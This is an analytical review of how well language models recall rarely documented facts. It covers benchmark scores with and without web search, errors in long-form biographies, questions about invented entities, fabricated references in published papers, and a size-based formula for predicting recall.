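Carbon and Fable tie at *p* ≈ 0.54. The net score uses *p* = 1, so Carbon wins comfortably. In the original paper, Jackson and colleagues suggested that a future version might lower the penalty to 0.5, where Fable would lead by less than a point. Carbon's first place therefore depends heavily on the choice of penalty.

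Fable can probably recall more of the answers than Carbon. To match Fable's 68% accuracy, Carbon would have to be right on about a quarter of the questions that it declined or answered only partly. When Kalai and colleagues made GPT-5-mini guess on SimpleQA, it correctly answered only about 9% of the questions it would otherwise have declined. Carbon might do better than a small model from 2025, but it would have to be right nearly three times as often.

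Artificial Analysis also includes the two measures in its overall Intelligence Index, where accuracy counts for 10% and the hallucination rate for 5%. If Fable correctly answered one of the ten questions it had declined, its accuracy would rise to 69%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 22/32 to 22/31, and its index score would fall very slightly. Because a correct answer can lower the score, this combination of measures is a poor target for training.

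### Which families know more and which guess less

The version 1 figures allow a rough split of each family's progress between knowing more and guessing more or less often. Each additional right answer adds one point to the net score, plus another if the older model would have guessed wrong. The gain from knowing more is therefore the rise in accuracy multiplied by (1 + the older model's hallucination rate). The rest of the change in net score comes from a change in how often the model guesses.

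| Models compared | Change in net score | From knowing more | From guessing less |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) to GPT-5.5 (extra high) | +28 | +30 | −2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra (both max) | +23 | +8 | +16 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to Fable 5.1 (max) | +39 | +46 | −8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro (high) | +30 | +32 | −2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) to Gemini 3.1 Pro | +17 | −1 | +18 |
| DeepSeek V3 to V3.2 (thinking) | +20 | +15 | +5 |
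| GLM-4.7 to GLM-5 (both thinking) | +37 | −5 | +41 |

Anthropic's long-run gain came entirely from its models recalling more facts, and was partly offset by more guessing. Google and OpenAI each raised accuracy first and cut guessing later. Google cut guessing further than OpenAI did, and Carbon's 59% on the revised test suggests that Google's accuracy did not fall as a result. Z AI's gain with GLM-5 came entirely from less guessing.

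"Knowing more" here means only higher accuracy, which could come from storing more facts or retrieving them better. Results with thinking turned off help separate the two. Without thinking, DeepSeek V3.2 got 24% right, and V3, which is about the same size, got 25%. All of DeepSeek's gain in the table therefore came from thinking, which fits Li's finding that models of a fixed size have hardly improved at recalling facts. OpenAI's models gained a little without thinking, from 24% for GPT-4.1 to 29% for GPT-5.2.

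Accuracy rose more in Anthropic's Sonnet models, from 28% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 38% for Sonnet 4.6, again without thinking. Some of that gain must come from lucky guesses, because the hallucination rate also rose, from 52% to 66%. But guesses on questions this specialized are seldom right, so Sonnet 4.6 could probably recall more facts without thinking. A larger model or better training could explain this.

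## What search adds for rarely documented subjects

Search can make up for a fact that a model never stored only if some web page states the fact and the model finds and reads that page. Answering a question such as "When was the cartoonist Doğan Güzel born?" takes five steps:

1. The model decides whether to search or to answer from its weights.
2. It writes a query, such as "Doğan Güzel cartoonist date of birth".
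3. A search engine ranks pages by how well they match the query and returns the top few.
4. Software fetches some of those pages and adds their text to the model's prompt.
5. The model answers from that text, from what it recalls or from both, or it declines.

A rare subject makes each step harder and leaves fewer other pages to use if the system misses or misreads one. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of finding and correctly reading any one page that states the fact, independently of the others. If *n* pages state it, the chance of succeeding with at least one is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which is 50% for one page and 97% for five. Real failures are not independent, because a bad query can miss all five pages at once, so extra pages help less than this calculation suggests.

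### Google DeepMind's separate tests of recall and search

The FACTS suite, which Google DeepMind published in December 2025, tests recall and search separately. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard*, the team built the recall test, FACTS Parametric, from questions that many users had shown interest in. They chose those on the least common topics and kept only questions that can be answered from Wikipedia and that five open-weight models all got wrong. One of the 2,104 questions asks who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*.

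FACTS Search has 1,884 questions, and every model uses the same search engine, Brave. About half the questions concern little-known subjects from Wikipedia, which the team described indirectly, the way "Yoko Ono's spouse" describes John Lennon. On an early set of these questions, the Gemini models of the time scored 30% without search and 38% with it. Another third of the questions combine several articles or database entries. People wrote the remaining 328, which the team calls "Hard Tail", but the answers can be hard to look up even when the facts are not rarely documented. One question asks how many solo albums the person with the most-followed Instagram account in 2017 had released by then.

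The table gives percentages, with wrong answers calculated from the other two search columns.

| Model | Parametric, correct | Search, correct | Search, declined | Search, wrong | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 4.4 | 11.8 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 16.9 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 12.6 | 23.5 | 3.6 |
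| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 67.9 | 22.5 | 9.6 | 4.0 |

The models' scores differ much less with search than without it. GPT-5-mini scored 60 points below Gemini 3 Pro on the Parametric test but only 16 below on the Search test, where it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. So a model that recalls few obscure facts can still be good at looking them up. The two tests use different questions, so subtracting one score from the other does not measure the benefit of search.

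Google DeepMind reports that errors fell by 55% on Search from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 35% on Parametric. Errors include every question the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. Their share of Search questions fell from 36.1% to 16.2%, while wrong answers alone fell by half.

The Search figure may overstate the improvement, because the team filtered the questions with earlier Gemini models and dropped some that Gemini could already answer with search. This kind of filtering makes an older related model look worse, as it did with GPT-4o on SimpleQA. The team filtered Parametric with open-weight models instead, so its smaller fall in errors is more trustworthy.

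Newer models have not always done better on Search. GPT-5.1 scored 62.4%, 15 points below GPT-5. The most recent scores are from a March 2026 newsletter by Doroshenko, which listed a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.6% on Search and 78.9% on Parametric, each about two points above Gemini 3 Pro.

### Why 95% on SimpleQA says little about the rarest facts

With search, models have nearly solved SimpleQA. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Search Preview and 95.1% for GPT-5 with thinking and search. GPT-4o scored 38% without search. Errors in the answer key leave little room for higher scores.

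But OpenAI had kept only questions whose answers two people found independently online. The 95% is good evidence that models can look up short facts of that kind, but it doesn't show how well they do on subjects that people search for without success.

With search, the best models can now find even very well-hidden facts. BrowseComp tests this with 1,266 questions designed so that no single search finds the answer. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 89.0% in a test by OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. It used Perplexity's search engine and had a budget of 25 turns. However, every BrowseComp question has an answer that can be found, so the score doesn't measure how models handle questions without one.

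### When models decide to search

Search can't help if a model confidently gives a wrong answer without using it. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) measured how often this happens, and its current version reports tests from August 2026. Four models answered 783 questions about facts from before May 2024, with and without search. Search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 76% to 91% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 41% to 75%. On the questions each model chose not to look up, GPT-5-mini was right 94% of the time and Haiku 79%.

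Models differ widely in how often they search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts from real users to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 140 of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash on 584, Grok 4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Instructions from the company explain only part of this difference. When the researchers gave o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478, still more than three times GPT-5.3-chat's 140.

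More searching did not reliably produce better answers. On the prompts that GPT-5.3-chat chose to look up, search raised its average factuality score from 2.8 to 3.5 out of 5. Claude's score fell slightly, from 3.4 to 3.3. An AI judge gave these scores, and it came within one point of human ratings only 67% to 77% of the time, so the small drop for Claude is weak evidence that search made its answers worse.

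For rare facts, what prompts a model to search may matter more than how often it searches. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested five commercial models from 2024 and 2025 on 200 questions about widely known facts and 200 about news published on two days in November 2025. GPT-5-mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for over 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the questions about widely known facts. Mistral Small searched for 39 of 191 news questions and answered 38 of them correctly. It declined to answer 90 of the rest, although it could have searched. Mistral Small was instructed to search only for current information or obscure facts it did not know, but a software fault kept this instruction from GPT-5-mini.

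In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's experiment, 58% of the news questions contained a time word such as "recent" or a year, compared with one of the 200 well-known questions. Each model's score was roughly the share of news questions it looked up and got right, minus the share it did not look up. GPT-5-mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 when the question had a time word and 0.57 to 0.58 when it did not. Many questions about rare facts, such as "When was Eliot, Maine, founded?", have no such cue to search, so models may search less reliably for old obscure facts than for new ones. The experiment did not test this directly.

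### Namesakes and badly aimed queries

Once a model decides to search, it has to turn the question into a query. Kale's second set has 288 questions whose answers changed after the models' training, such as who currently holds an office. GPT-5 answered 71% of them correctly with its own search tool and 91% with a separate pipeline built on Google Search, so the answers were clearly online. Kale found that most failures came from badly written queries or poor choices of source. Kale had chosen well-documented facts that one or two searches should find, and a poor query is even less likely to succeed when the subject is rarely documented.

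*AfriBizClaims*, a test from November 2026, covers subjects much closer to the long tail. In *Attribute or Abstain*, Gibba, Mandara and Mohamed (2026) wrote 150 requests about companies in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Senegal and Mozambique. Sixty-six of them name one company and ask for details such as its city, sector or registration number. The researchers compared three systems, all using the same DeepSeek model. One fetched the top five Google results, another searched a fixed collection of pages with BM25, a word-matching method, and the third was Konexium, a more elaborate research agent they had built.

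Konexium answered no question about a named company correctly. It started no research on 45 of the 66 requests and ran a generic search on the other 21. It apparently treated questions such as "Is X registered and operating in Nigeria?" as requests for firms that help register companies. When asked about Benue Crestline Agro Industries Ltd, which does not exist, it returned 17 such firms. This shows how a query that drops the subject's name can return plausible pages about something else, though one faulty product is weak evidence about agents in general.

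The simpler systems sometimes confused companies with similar names. For Dana Pharmaceuticals, one cited a list that contained Dana Drugs Limited. Ranking can cause such mistakes even when the query is good. Many search systems now turn each text into a list of numbers and return the pages whose numbers are closest to the query's. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on training such systems for rare subjects, found that they have trouble telling apart rare names that differ by only a few letters. The distinctive part of the name rarely appears in their training data, so they match mainly on a common part such as "John".

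Some subjects are also hard for search systems to find when the query does not name them. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) used the opening paragraph of one subject's Wikipedia article as the query and checked whether the systems ranked a related subject highly. For example, a paragraph on Romanesque architecture should lead to a particular St. Martin's Church. Contriever, the system used in the PopQA experiments, ranked the related subject in its top 50 out of 800 about 11% of the time, compared with about 6% for picking 50 at random. Most people who want to know about the church would type its name, so this result overstates the problem for simple questions. It matters more for questions that identify a subject only by description, as many in FACTS Search do.

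The researchers improved the rankings by adding text from Wikipedia to documents about hard-to-find subjects. This method cannot be used for subjects that have no Wikipedia article.

### Pages that models cannot read or should not trust

Search helps only if the software can open the pages it finds. In tests for *Needle in the Web* (2025), three open-source agents often received an empty page or an error message, even from heavily visited sites such as CNN. Some publishers also deliberately block AI companies. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* counted how often six chatbots cited BBC News, which restricts automated access. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none. Other outlets usually cover the same news as a blocked BBC story, but if a page about a village or a small company is blocked, there may be no other source.

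Those citation counts come from a larger experiment in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tested chatbots on 2,100 questions written from same-day reports by six regional BBC services. Fresh news resembles a rare fact because the model's weights cannot contain it and few pages may have reported it yet. The best chatbots answered over 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but did 11% to 13% worse when they had to write the answer themselves.

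All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, where accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other services. When answering in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a summary of the same experiment, attributes 38.8% of the errors to failed retrieval. In another 32.7%, the chatbot found a page on the right topic but took details from it that did not answer the question.

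Similar reading errors occurred with the African companies. Gibba and colleagues examined 19 failures from the two simpler systems. In six of them, the system gave the location of something else, such as a factory or a job posting, as the company's city. Still, the pages that these systems cited supported about 98% of their claims overall. This figure depends on an AI judge, and an attempt to validate it with human annotators failed, mainly because the annotators accepted claims about the wrong company.

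Checking an answer against its cited page shows only whether the page contains the claim. If the only page about a company is an outdated directory entry, an answer that copies the old address counts as supported. For a famous company, a model can detect conflicts between pages.

AI agents also draw more on other websites when a company's own site is hard for them to read. *AX is the New AEO* (2026) studied agents gathering information about 1,056 businesses. When agents could easily use a business's site, its own pages supplied 78% of the answer and web search supplied 12%. When they could not, the site's share fell to 58% and web search's rose to 25%. There is a risk that machine-written pages will increasingly supply the missing information, and that one model's unverified output will become another model's source. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens with rarely documented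 subjects.

A model can add details that a page does not contain, even when it has retrieved the right page. Fan and colleagues asked for longer, cited answers on law, medicine, research and coding. Roughly 30% of the checkable claims from Claude Opus 4.5 lacked support with search on, compared with about 60% without it.

### How far search closes the gap

Search has narrowed the accuracy gap between rare and common facts in some tests. On PopQA, retrieval helped most with the least popular subjects, and in *WorldBench* it nearly removed the accuracy gap between questions about rich and poor countries. But few researchers break down the accuracy of search-assisted systems by subject popularity, and no such results seem to exist for the leading chatbots with live web search.

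The clearest recent figures come from a system that answers questions about pictures using a collection of Wikipedia and Wikidata entries. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) reports its accuracy by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views:

| Monthly page views | Accuracy with retrieval |
|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | 74.3% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 65.8% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 54.2% |
| Under 100 | 41.2% |

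A rival system had nearly the same gap between the top and bottom groups, 31 points compared with 33. The paper attributes this to the collection, which had no entry on the subject in 26% of 1,200 failures. In another 12%, the collection had an entry but the system didn't find it. The missing entries are good evidence that coverage matters, but they may not explain the whole gap. The system also has to recognize what is in the picture, which is probably harder for obscure subjects.

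*AfriBizClaims* gives a rough idea of how much is missing from the open web. Its questions about 42 real companies asked for 252 details. Gibba and colleagues found a page stating 198 of them, found none for 32 and could not tell whether one existed for the other 22. The system that used Google results correctly supplied 78% of the 198, or about two-thirds of the 230 details that could be classified. The companies included Safaricom, one of Kenya's largest, so the missing share is probably higher for small firms alone.

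Search has therefore largely solved the problem of recalling rarely documented facts when an open, readable page states the fact and the subject has a distinctive name. Better search tools could reduce the problems caused by namesakes and blocked pages. No search tool can find a fact that nobody has put online, and in that case the best a model can do is decline to answer.

Models can withhold unsupported details when the instructions are strict. Gibba and colleagues told their two simpler systems to leave a detail blank unless a source stated it, and neither system gave any details about the 24 fictitious companies. Agents with a looser task do worse. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) examined 63 failures by a search agent on questions that describe a person, place or work through several clues. In 33 of them, the agent reported finding no match. In the other 30, it gave an answer that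 fitted only some of the clues.

Access to search may make models slightly less willing to decline questions they can't answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because they concerned the future, contained a false premise or left out essential information. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions that models correctly declined fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of that drop came from one model with 3 billion parameters, and without it the average fall was about 2.5 percentage points.

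Models were more likely to decline to answer when the retrieved text indicated that the question had no answer. People publish web pages saying this about famous unsolved problems, but hardly anyone publishes one to say that a minor painter's birthplace is unknown.

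## Biographies, citations and invented names in longer answers

When asked for Doğan Güzel's date of birth, a model can give a date or decline to answer. A request for a biography of Güzel doesn't specify which facts to include. The model can write only what it recalls well, or it can add a birthplace and a list of awards because biographies usually have them. A long answer can therefore have low precision, meaning that sources support few of its claims, or low recall, meaning that it leaves out much of what is known.

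### FActScore and the biographies of 2023

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits each model-written biography into single claims to measure precision. For example, "Mary I was Queen of England and Ireland from July 1553" contains one claim about England, one about Ireland and one about the date. The score is the share of claims that a chosen source supports, averaged over all responses except refusals.

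FActScore (Min et al., 2023) tested three systems on biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Annotators corrected a machine-made list of each biography's claims and checked them against English Wikipedia, for about $4 per biography. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims in a biography by InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which used search.

Wikipedia supported 80% of ChatGPT's claims about the people who appeared most often in training text, but only 16% of its claims about the rarest. Some of the unsupported claims were true but missing from Wikipedia, which has little information on obscure people. Min and colleagues searched elsewhere on the web for 30 of the unsupported claims about rare people and confirmed only three. At that rate, including claims confirmed elsewhere would raise the 16% to about 24%.

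Even with search, PerplexityAI's precision was half as high for the rarest people as for the most frequent ones, although retrieval had helped most with rare subjects in tests of short questions. Precision also fell towards the end of a biography in all three systems. Biographies tend to begin with widely repeated details such as nationality and profession, and an early mistake can lead to later ones. A test of short answers would miss both effects.

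FActScore checks each claim separately, so a biography that mixes up two people can get full marks. This flaw matters for obscure people because they are easy to confuse with namesakes. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a misleading paragraph about Dick Hanley that scores 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim in it.

### How writing less raises precision

FActScore does not measure how detailed an answer is, so a model can raise its score by leaving out anything it is unsure of. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision in 2023, but GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT made 37.

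*Beyond Questions* prompts models to list everything they can recall about a subject, then compares the list with Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages. Raising Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning effort from low to high increased its recall from 17% to 31% but lowered its precision from 71% to 54%. The model returned an empty list for 90 of 500 subjects at low effort and 15 at high effort, so much of the change came from answering for more subjects.

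LongFact, a 2024 test with 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, according to *Beyond Precision* (2026), corrects for short answers by setting a target number of supported claims, *K*, based on the length that people prefer. If an answer makes *N* claims and sources support *S* of them, then for any *S* up to *K*:

precision = *S* / *N*

recall at *K* = *S* / *K*

F1 at *K* = 2*S* / (*N* + *K*)

The last line is the harmonic mean of the first two. With *K* = 32, an answer with ten claims, all supported, scores 48%. An answer with 40 claims, 30 of them supported, scores 83%.

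This correction works less well for rare subjects, because *K* stays the same however few facts the model can recall. Suppose a model can reliably recall only eight facts about a minor painter. If it gives only those eight, it scores 40%. If it adds 12 guesses and four are right, it scores 46%, although the answer now contains eight false claims. SimpleQA's F-score creates the same incentive to guess.

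*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of score, with *K* = 32, for a set of long answers called LongWiki. Claude 3 Haiku had higher precision than Claude 3 Sonnet (65% against 57%) but lower recall (59% against 65%), and their combined scores were almost equal. GPT-4o had the best combined score, with 71% precision and 85% recall. LongWiki leaves out the more obscure half of the Wikipedia pages, because models might decline too many questions about them, so its scores are weak evidence about rare subjects.

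### Rare subjects in the tests of 2026

*The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent equivalent to the 2023 biographies. It covers 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, divided into head, torso and tail as in *Head-to-Tail*, using Wikipedia page views. The researchers scored long descriptions of these subjects using the FActScore method. The table shows the percentage of claims that the subject's own Wikipedia page supported.

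| Subject | Model | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | GPT-5 | 74 | 63 | 50 |
| Rivers | Llama 3 8B | 58 | 42 | 25 |
| Disasters | GPT-5 | 88 | 85 | 63 |
| Disasters | Llama 3 8B | 72 | 70 | 43 |
| Cars | GPT-5 | 77 | 72 | 63 |
| Cars | Llama 3 8B | 53 | 48 | 32 |

GPT-5's precision was 14 to 25 points lower on obscure subjects than on famous ones, and Llama's was 21 to 33 points lower. Neither model wrote much less about obscure subjects. GPT-5 made about 30 claims when describing a famous river and 27 for an obscure one, and it made 25 claims about a disaster whether it was famous or obscure. Its answers about obscure subjects evidently included details it could not recall reliably.

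The exact size of the gap is uncertain. When Braslavski and colleagues let the checking program use other Wikipedia pages too, GPT-5's gap on rivers shrank from 24 points to 13. Most of that change came from a lower score on famous rivers, which extra evidence should not cause. The program probably used less relevant paragraphs instead of better ones. The tail also excludes subjects with very short Wikipedia articles, so the rarest are missing.

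A simpler check on river lengths supports the general result. GPT-5's average error was 10% for head rivers and 17% for tail rivers, while Llama's rose from 7% to 63%. For tail rivers, 420 of GPT-5's lengths could be compared with Wikidata, against 496 of Llama's, so GPT-5 may have omitted some low-confidence answers.

*Beyond Questions* found a different pattern in GPT-5.4. As subjects became more obscure, the model's recall fell but its precision rose slightly, from 62% to 69%. DeepSeek V3.2 followed the older pattern, with precision falling from 48% to 37%. Each figure comes from a sample of 500 claims, so GPT-5.4's 7-point rise is only moderate evidence that it was more reliable on obscure subjects, but better evidence that its precision did not fall sharply.

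The instructions in *Beyond Questions* probably explain part of the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. They tell models that a less popular subject may have only five or ten facts, and to return an empty list if they don't know the subject. Someone who asks a chatbot to describe a river usually doesn't say that a short answer is acceptable.

Models are weak on rare subjects in long answers as well as short ones, but in long answers the weakness can take a different form. A weaker model, or one that writes to a usual length, makes more false claims, while a stronger model that can stop early mostly leaves facts out. Judged by precision alone, the stronger model would seem to have no problem with rare subjects, even though it recalls fewer facts about them.

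Performance has improved unevenly over time. *Beyond Questions* ran nine OpenAI models on 200 Wikipedia subjects, most of them not very popular, and combined precision and recall into one score. The score rose from 19% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 51% for GPT-5.5. In between, GPT-5 scored 23%, GPT-5.1 45% and GPT-5.2 28%. Precision stayed between 60% and 86%, so most of the change in the score came from recall. GPT-5.2 had the highest precision of the nine but a recall of only 17%, probably because it wrote less than GPT-5.1 rather than because it had lost that much knowledge.

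Researchers still use FActScore's biographies, though not always to measure recall of rare facts. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) used them to test a method that keeps Llama 3.1 70B from copying protected text by blending its predictions with those of a much smaller model. Sources supported 53% of the blended system's claims and 9% of the small model's. These averages cover people of every level of fame, and neither is the score of Llama 3.1 70B alone, so they cannot be used to tell whether the accuracy gap between biographies of famous and obscure people has changed since 2023.

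### Questions about things that do not exist

Invented names are an extreme test of whether a model declines to answer when it has no information. Bang and colleagues created some by recombining words from the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, such as *Penapis lusitanica*. They also had language models make up businesses, events and products, and used a search engine to check that none existed. They then asked 13 models to describe the invented things. The false acceptance rate is the percentage of replies that treat the invented thing as real.

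The last column of the table comes from another part of *HalluLens*, which has 5,000 short questions with answers in Wikipedia. The researchers generate new questions for each run so models cannot learn the answers in advance.

| Model | False acceptance, species and medicines | False acceptance, businesses, events and products | Declined real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5 | 2.3 | 56.8 |
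| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 6.6 | 83.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5 | 13.4 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 18.7 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 | 14.8 | 20.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7 | 78.0 | 7.8 |

Llama 3.1 8B's low rates mean little, because it also declined 83% of the real questions. Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3 Sonnet are easier to compare, because they declined almost the same share of real questions. Claude described the invented species and medicines five times as often as Llama 3.1 405B, so it seems to have been worse at telling unfamiliar names from familiar ones.

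Most models did much worse on species and medicines than on businesses and products. The recombined names contain parts of real ones, so a model may recognize half the name and describe something related to it. Models could make the same mistake with real but rarely documented species.

Models of 2026 still fail tests that ask about invented terms. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested 21 models on more than 60,000 such terms and found average hallucination rates as high as 86.7%. Even leading models often failed to decline, especially when the question assumed the term was real. Jung and Gonen also found that researchers can use invented terms in place of rare concepts when studying how models behave.

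In *Beyond Questions*, GPT-5.4 listed facts for 22 of 100 invented subjects, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. A model might reasonably describe one of these subjects, the "iPhone 19 Pro", as a future product, but this does not apply to most of the others. GPT-5, by contrast, rarely gave false answers about invented microbes when it could answer "NA". The rates depend so much on the prompt's wording and the kind of name that they do not establish a trend from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4.

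### Fabricated references in published papers

Citations are among the details models commonly invent in longer texts, and anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Typing errors and gaps in the databases made some titles impossible to find even before ChatGPT, so they counted only the increase over that earlier rate. By August 2025, the estimated share of fabricated references was 0.27% in a sample of biomedical journal articles, 0.39% on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for social science and law. They estimate that the four collections they studied contained about 147,000 fabricated references for 2025.

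Counts of fabricated references have also risen. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarizes a study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, which found that one in 2,828 biomedical papers contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found three fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

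The trend is clear, but the rate of fabrication is uncertain. With about 51 references per paper, the estimate from Zhao and colleagues for biomedical articles implies roughly one fabricated reference for every seven papers, far more than the *Lancet* study found. Their method may count some real but hard-to-find works as fabricated, while a count of confirmed cases is bound to miss some fabrications. Both methods could also miss subtler errors. *Testing Our Foundations* describes a reference that a search for titles alone would accept. Its title and venue are real, but the listed authors, all prominent in the field, had nothing to do with the paper.

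These counts do not show that models have become worse at recalling references. The number that reaches print depends on three things:

fabricated references in print = references taken from models × share fabricated × share nobody catches

In a 2023 test by Walters and Wilder, GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 fabricated 18%, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). If authors had switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 but taken ten times as many references from it, and had checked them no more carefully, the number of fabricated references in print would have more than tripled.

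Zhao and colleagues found evidence that the way people use language models affects how often fabricated references appear. These references were more common in fields and papers whose writing showed more signs of AI assistance. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, which the researchers think may reflect new tools that search for literature and generate citations automatically. Checks often miss fabricated references. An estimated 79% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, and 85% of those in a sample of biology preprints were still there when a journal published the paper.

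Court filings have the same problem, and counts of them can also miss cases, because an invented citation usually becomes known only if a judge or an opposing lawyer looks it up. To measure the models themselves, researchers have to give each one the same requests, as a recent comparison of 38 models on scholarly references did.

When the fabricated references listed real people as authors, those people had published 69% more papers than the authors listed on comparable real references. Models seem to fill gaps with names that appear often in their training text. The real papers they suggest are also unusually well known. In a 2024 test by Algaba and colleagues, also summarized in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, the real papers that GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 suggested had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of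 the papers researchers had actually cited. A model can therefore list only real references and still leave out most of the little-known work on a subject.

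## Which trends can be extrapolated

A forecast of accuracy on rare facts needs a rule that links accuracy to something easier to project, such as model size. The most explicit rule so far comes from *Predictable Confabulations*, which compared how well 38 models recall scholarly references. The researchers asked each model for ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32.

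SourceVerify, an automated service, checked 8,913 references. Correct titles, authors, years, venues and identifiers raised a reference's score, and wrong ones lowered it. Another model scored whether each paper was on topic, and the two scores were multiplied to rate the reference's quality from 0 to 1. One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify, which is a conflict of interest, but the others compared its verdicts with human ratings. Its verdicts matched the ratings 94.4% of the time, and it never accepted a fabricated reference as real.

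The rule fits 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, none of them a mixture of experts:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 × log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

*P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of works on the topic in the database OpenAlex, and σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The paper does not give the unit of *P*, but only billions fit its results. With *P* in billions, the formula gives 0.69 for Llama 3.1 405B on a typical topic with about 38,000 works, and the two versions of that model averaged 0.64 and 0.70. If *P* counted single parameters, the formula would predict almost perfect recall for every model.

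### Working the formula for a rare topic

A topic with a tenth as many works needs a model about twice as large to reach the same quality, because log₁₀ *P* has to rise by 0.46 / 1.48, or 0.31, and 10 to the power 0.31 is about 2.

The same formula gives the size needed for a quality of 0.9 on the topic with 32 works. The curve reaches 0.9 when the expression in brackets equals ln 9, or 2.197, so:

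log₁₀ *P* = (2.197 + 5.19 − 0.46 × log₁₀ 32) / 1.48 ≈ 4.52

The published coefficients give about 33 trillion parameters, but the paper reports about 50 trillion, some 30 times the size of the largest model it tested. Rounding can't explain the difference, because any coefficients that round to the published ones give between 31 and 36 trillion. The paper's figure may come from a slightly different fit.

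This discrepancy matters less for a forecast than the answer's sensitivity to small changes in the coefficients. Raising or lowering the coefficient of 1.48 by its standard error of 0.09, with the others fixed, gives 18 or 66 trillion. The real uncertainty is larger still, because the standard errors treat all 384 combinations of model and topic as independent, although each model supplies 24 of them.

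DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, provides a rough check of the formula beyond the fitted range. On climate change, a topic with 1.2 million works, the formula predicts a quality of 0.91, and the model scored 0.90. On rural school dropout, the formula predicts 0.56, and the model scored 0.43. Starting from that score, the formula predicts that a model would need about 76 trillion parameters to reach 0.9 on rural school dropout. But the score of 0.43 is based on only ten references, so it may be low by chance.

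### What the formula leaves out

Size and topic together explain 60% of the variation in quality, but a single model can score far from what they predict. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3 8B without thinking scored 0.05, although they are the same size. Under the formula, that gap corresponds to a 27-fold difference in parameters. Newer models do not always score higher. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45, while the older Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.61.

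Within the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, quality rose by 0.22 to 0.24 for each tenfold increase in model size, though each family had only three to six models. Scores at a given size varied more between families, so it is safer to project how much a family will gain from larger models than to predict a new model's score from its size alone.

The study is also observational. Its researchers did not enlarge a model while holding everything else constant, and they note that model size and training data quality tend to rise together from one generation to the next. If part of the measured slope comes from better data, adding parameters alone will improve recall less than the formula predicts. Training on more text about neglected topics could also improve recall without making the model larger.

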